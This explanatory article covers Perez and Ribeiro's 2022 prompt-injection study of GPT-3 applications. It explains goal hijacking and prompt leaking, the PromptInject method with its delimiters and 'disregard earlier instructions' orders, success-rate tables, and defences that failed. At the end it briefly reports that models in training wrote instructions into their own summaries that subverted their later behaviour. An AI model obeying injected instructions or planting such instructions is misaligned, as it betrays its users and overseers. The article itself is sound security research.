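The two collections were also fairly easy. In the later study by Fang and colleagues, every network with more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet scored above 98.5% on EuroSAT. Melanomas are harder to separate from ordinary moles, so fewer clusters would probably pass the 80% test. Skimming photographs would not give a reliable diagnosis either.

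Perez and colleagues did not try the method on skin images. They planned to apply it to text next and expected two difficulties: methods for reusing trained networks were less developed for text than for images, and an expert cannot take in a cluster of texts at a glance.

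## AE Studio and the study of attacks on GPT-3

Perez's next known work on text came out in November 2022, almost four years after the labelling study. Perez and Ian Ribeiro measured how easily a hostile user could take over an application built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) reported that a simple handwritten attack worked on more than half of the applications they tried.

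The paper came from AE Studio, a company that builds software and machine-learning products for clients and spends some of its own money on research. Its research began with brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, and later expanded to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In January 2022 the company won the Neural Latents Benchmark, a contest in modelling recordings of brain activity. Perez's part in that win, if any, is undocumented. On its alignment site, AE Studio now describes its purpose as "advancing human agency by making sure AI doesn't kill us all".

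In their abstract, Perez and Ribeiro justify the work by saying that few studies had looked at what malicious users could do to language models. Their personal reasons are undocumented. Two months later, Hodgeson (2023) explained AE Studio's reasons on the company's blog, in *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*. Hodgeson wrote that more and more products relied on language models that were easy to manipulate, and that the company had come to see misaligned artificial general intelligence as a threat to human existence. The post does not quote Perez, and it is partly an advertisement, since it ends by inviting clients to hire the company.

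### Which Perez?

Perez's start date and job titles at AE Studio are undocumented, as are any later research and whether Perez still works there.

The paper's submission record lists the submitter as "Fábio Vinícius Moreira Perez", whose initials match those of "Fábio V. M. Perez", a co-author of the 2020 Instituto de Pesquisas Eldorado paper on print defects. The two are very probably the same person, which would place Perez at Eldorado at some point before AE Studio.

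The link to Unicamp is weaker. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, the code for the 2018 augmentation study is in a GitHub account called "fabioperez", but its entry does not mention AE Studio. Unicamp's list of conference papers still gives the name as "Fabio Luis". A clerical error there seems more likely than two researchers called Fábio Perez doing such similar work a year apart, but this is an inference.

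### Prompt injection before the paper

In 2022 an application built on GPT-3 was often little more than a template. The developer wrote an instruction, such as to translate a text into French, and the program added the user's text after it and sent both to the model to continue. The model could not reliably distinguish the developer's words from the user's, so a user could type a new instruction in place of the text and get the model to follow it.

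Jon Cefalu reported this weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, according to NCC Group's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, and Riley Goodside made it public with examples in September. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models could similarly have one field for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such fields, but attacks in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the existing design of language models.

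Other defences soon failed too. Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but the trick still worked. Putting the user's text in quotation marks looked promising until Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Marco Buono showed that a second model used to detect attacks could also be manipulated into reporting that nothing had happened.

On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users got the bot to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

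Clark (2022), in *Import AI 303*, compared the new attacks to adversarial images, which are subtly altered to make a computer vision system misclassify them. Researchers had worked on that problem for years without fully solving it, and Clark expected the same trouble with the new generation of models.

Most of this evidence consisted of single examples. Willison also linked to a recent academic paper on handwritten attacks, so Perez and Ribeiro were not the first researchers to study the subject. They added a count of how often the same attack worked across many applications.

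Perez and Ribeiro presented the paper at a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The ML Safety Newsletter had announced a deadline of 30 September, 18 days after Willison's post. Unless the organisers extended the deadline, the two either wrote their first version in under three weeks or started before the attack had its name. They posted the public version on 17 November.

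### Thirty-five applications

Perez and Ribeiro studied attacks with two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the application abandon its task and print text the attacker chose. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Those instructions may be valuable to the company that wrote them, and someone who has read them can design a better attack.

To test both, the researchers wrote a program called PromptInject, which assembles attacks from interchangeable parts:

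1. It takes the developer's instruction for one of 35 sample applications, which Perez and Ribeiro collected from OpenAI's own page of examples. One typical task is correcting grammar.
2. In place of ordinary user text, it inserts an attack. This contains an order to disregard the earlier instructions and, for goal hijacking, the target text. It may also contain a delimiter, a row of characters that sets the attack apart from the text around it.
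3. It sends the result to GPT-3 and compares the output with the target text or the hidden instructions.
4. After all 35 applications, it changes one part of the attack and repeats the test.

Changing one part at a time shows how much that part matters, as testing single image alterations did in the 2018 skin study, but it does not show how the parts interact. For example, a delimiter that helps with one wording might have no effect with another.

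In the main setting, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time, which is 20.5 applications out of 35. The half application arises because the figure is an average over several runs. The table shows what happened when Perez and Ribeiro changed the delimiter or the target text:

| Part of the attack | Version | Success rate | Applications out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiter | None | 43.6% | 15.3 |
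| Delimiter | 4 characters | 52.2% | 18.3 |
| Delimiter | 10 characters | 58.6% | 20.5 |
| Delimiter | 20 characters | 56.4% | 19.7 |
| Target text | Statement of hatred | 58.6% | 20.5 |
| Target text | Call to violence | 49.3% | 17.3 |
| Target text | Harmless | 70.0% | 24.5 |

A delimiter clearly helped: at its best length, the attack succeeded on about five more applications than it did without one. According to AE Studio's web page on the paper, longer delimiters work better, but the longest one did worse than the one half its length, by less than one application. Small changes of wording also mattered. In a separate comparison, replacing one verb in the order raised the success rate from 35.7% to 43.6%.

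The harmless text was the easiest to inject, so a developer who tested an application only with offensive texts would underestimate the risk. Harmfulness may not have caused the difference, since the study compared only three texts, which also differed in wording.

Prompt leaking was harder. A direct order to print the hidden instructions worked on one application in every run, a success rate of 2.9%. Presenting the request as a proofreading task raised the rate to 12.1%, and adding one word to that version raised it to 23.6%, or about 8 applications.

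These were all sample prompts, so the rates describe GPT-3 with only an instruction and no checks on what users typed or what the model returned. AE Studio's page refers to "production settings", and GPT-3 was in wide commercial use, but a finished product might have included such checks.

### How much chance is involved

The abstract emphasises GPT-3's "stochastic nature". The model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on another try. That would be a problem for developers, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

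The main result gives little support to this. Suppose each application had independently given in 58.6% of the time. The number of successes would then have varied between runs with a standard deviation of

√(35 × 0.586 × 0.414) ≈ 2.9 applications

The reported standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.6 of an application, so the attack must have succeeded on mostly the same applications each time. In this setting, an attacker would have gained more by rewording the attack than by repeating it.

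The result could be different at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. *Prompt-based Attack on LLMs*, a student's course review by salikadave, lists temperature among the factors that affected the success rates but gives no figures.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

AE Studio concludes more broadly from the study that more capable models are more vulnerable, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Perez and Ribeiro tested five versions of GPT-3. In order of increasing size, the models are Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, the last of which came in more than one version.

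There is a second set of results to compare with theirs. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, describe experiments they ran at New York University in 2022, using PromptInject with 35 prompts and five attack texts for each of the two aims. These are the goal-hijacking rates from both studies:

| Model | Perez and Ribeiro | Sandoval and colleagues |
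|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 13.8% | 26% |
| text-babbage-001 | 29.5% | 31% |
| text-curie-001 | 23.8% | 18% |
| text-davinci-001 | 30.5% | – |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.6% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 24.28% |

Vulnerability does not rise steadily with model size in either column. In the first, Babbage, Curie and the older Davinci are within 2.4 applications of one another, and Babbage did worse than the larger Curie. The apparent trend comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, Ada and text-davinci-002. In the second column, the largest model was slightly less vulnerable than the smallest.

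Sandoval and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vulnerability rises with size, and write that Davinci appears four times as vulnerable as Ada, but their own table contradicts this. They also write that they reproduced the original results, which is true only in that the attacks worked again. Ada's rate was almost twice as high as before, and prompt leaking failed completely on Babbage, Curie and Davinci.

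The biggest jump in the original study, from 30.5% to 58.6%, is between two versions of Davinci, so a difference in training is a more natural explanation than size. The choice of attack may also have contributed. Perez and Ribeiro apparently compared delimiters and target texts on text-davinci-002, since the same 58.6% appears in those comparisons. If they then used the best delimiter on all five models, the other four were tested with an attack chosen because it worked well on a different model.

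AE Studio's reading still has a sensible idea behind it. Sandoval and colleagues point out that a model must be able to follow instructions before anyone can hijack it with one. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, tended to write something related to the attack instead of obeying it, and the attacks succeeded only 7.85% of the time. This explains why a very weak model resists, but a stronger one isn't necessarily easier to fool, because it could also be better at recognising whose instructions to obey, especially if its developers train it to. Results from five old models in one family cannot show which effect is stronger in later ones.

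Sandoval and colleagues tried that kind of training. They put tags around the user's text and fine-tuned the three smaller GPT-3 models on examples in which the correct answer ignored any instructions between the tags. Goal hijacking fell to 0% on all three. They acknowledge that the method generalises poorly to new kinds of attack, so this result is mostly evidence that the models had learned to resist the attacks in PromptInject.

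### Award and later use

Hodgeson reports that the workshop accepted more than a hundred papers and gave ten of them best paper awards, including one to Perez and Ribeiro for adversarial robustness. The evidence for their award comes from AE Studio. The conference lists *Ignore Previous Prompt* but does not mention a prize. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* is independent evidence that the workshop gave such awards, as it announces one for a different paper. The organisers had set aside $50,000 for the best papers.

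The paper's terms have remained in use longer than the models it tested. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the aims of prompt injection into goal hijacking and prompt leaking, and credits Perez and Ribeiro for the distinction. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a model for detecting attacks, also uses both terms. It lists many more attacks, including planting false information in an AI agent's memory and hiding instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools.

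Those additions reflect a change in how people use language models. In the 2022 study, the attacker was the person typing into the application, and the worst outcome was offensive text or a leaked prompt. An agent reads web pages and files that other people wrote and can act on what it reads. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that material, and the user may never see them.

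Prompt injection remains unsolved. Willison (2025) recounts in *The Summer of Johann* that the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on vulnerable AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. In June 2026, the security researchers Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson still treated indirect injection as a leading concern on Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. OpenAI has since reported, as Willison notes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, that some models in training wrote instructions that subverted their own later behaviour. The models put these instructions in the summaries that an agent writes, and then continues from, when it runs short of room for text.
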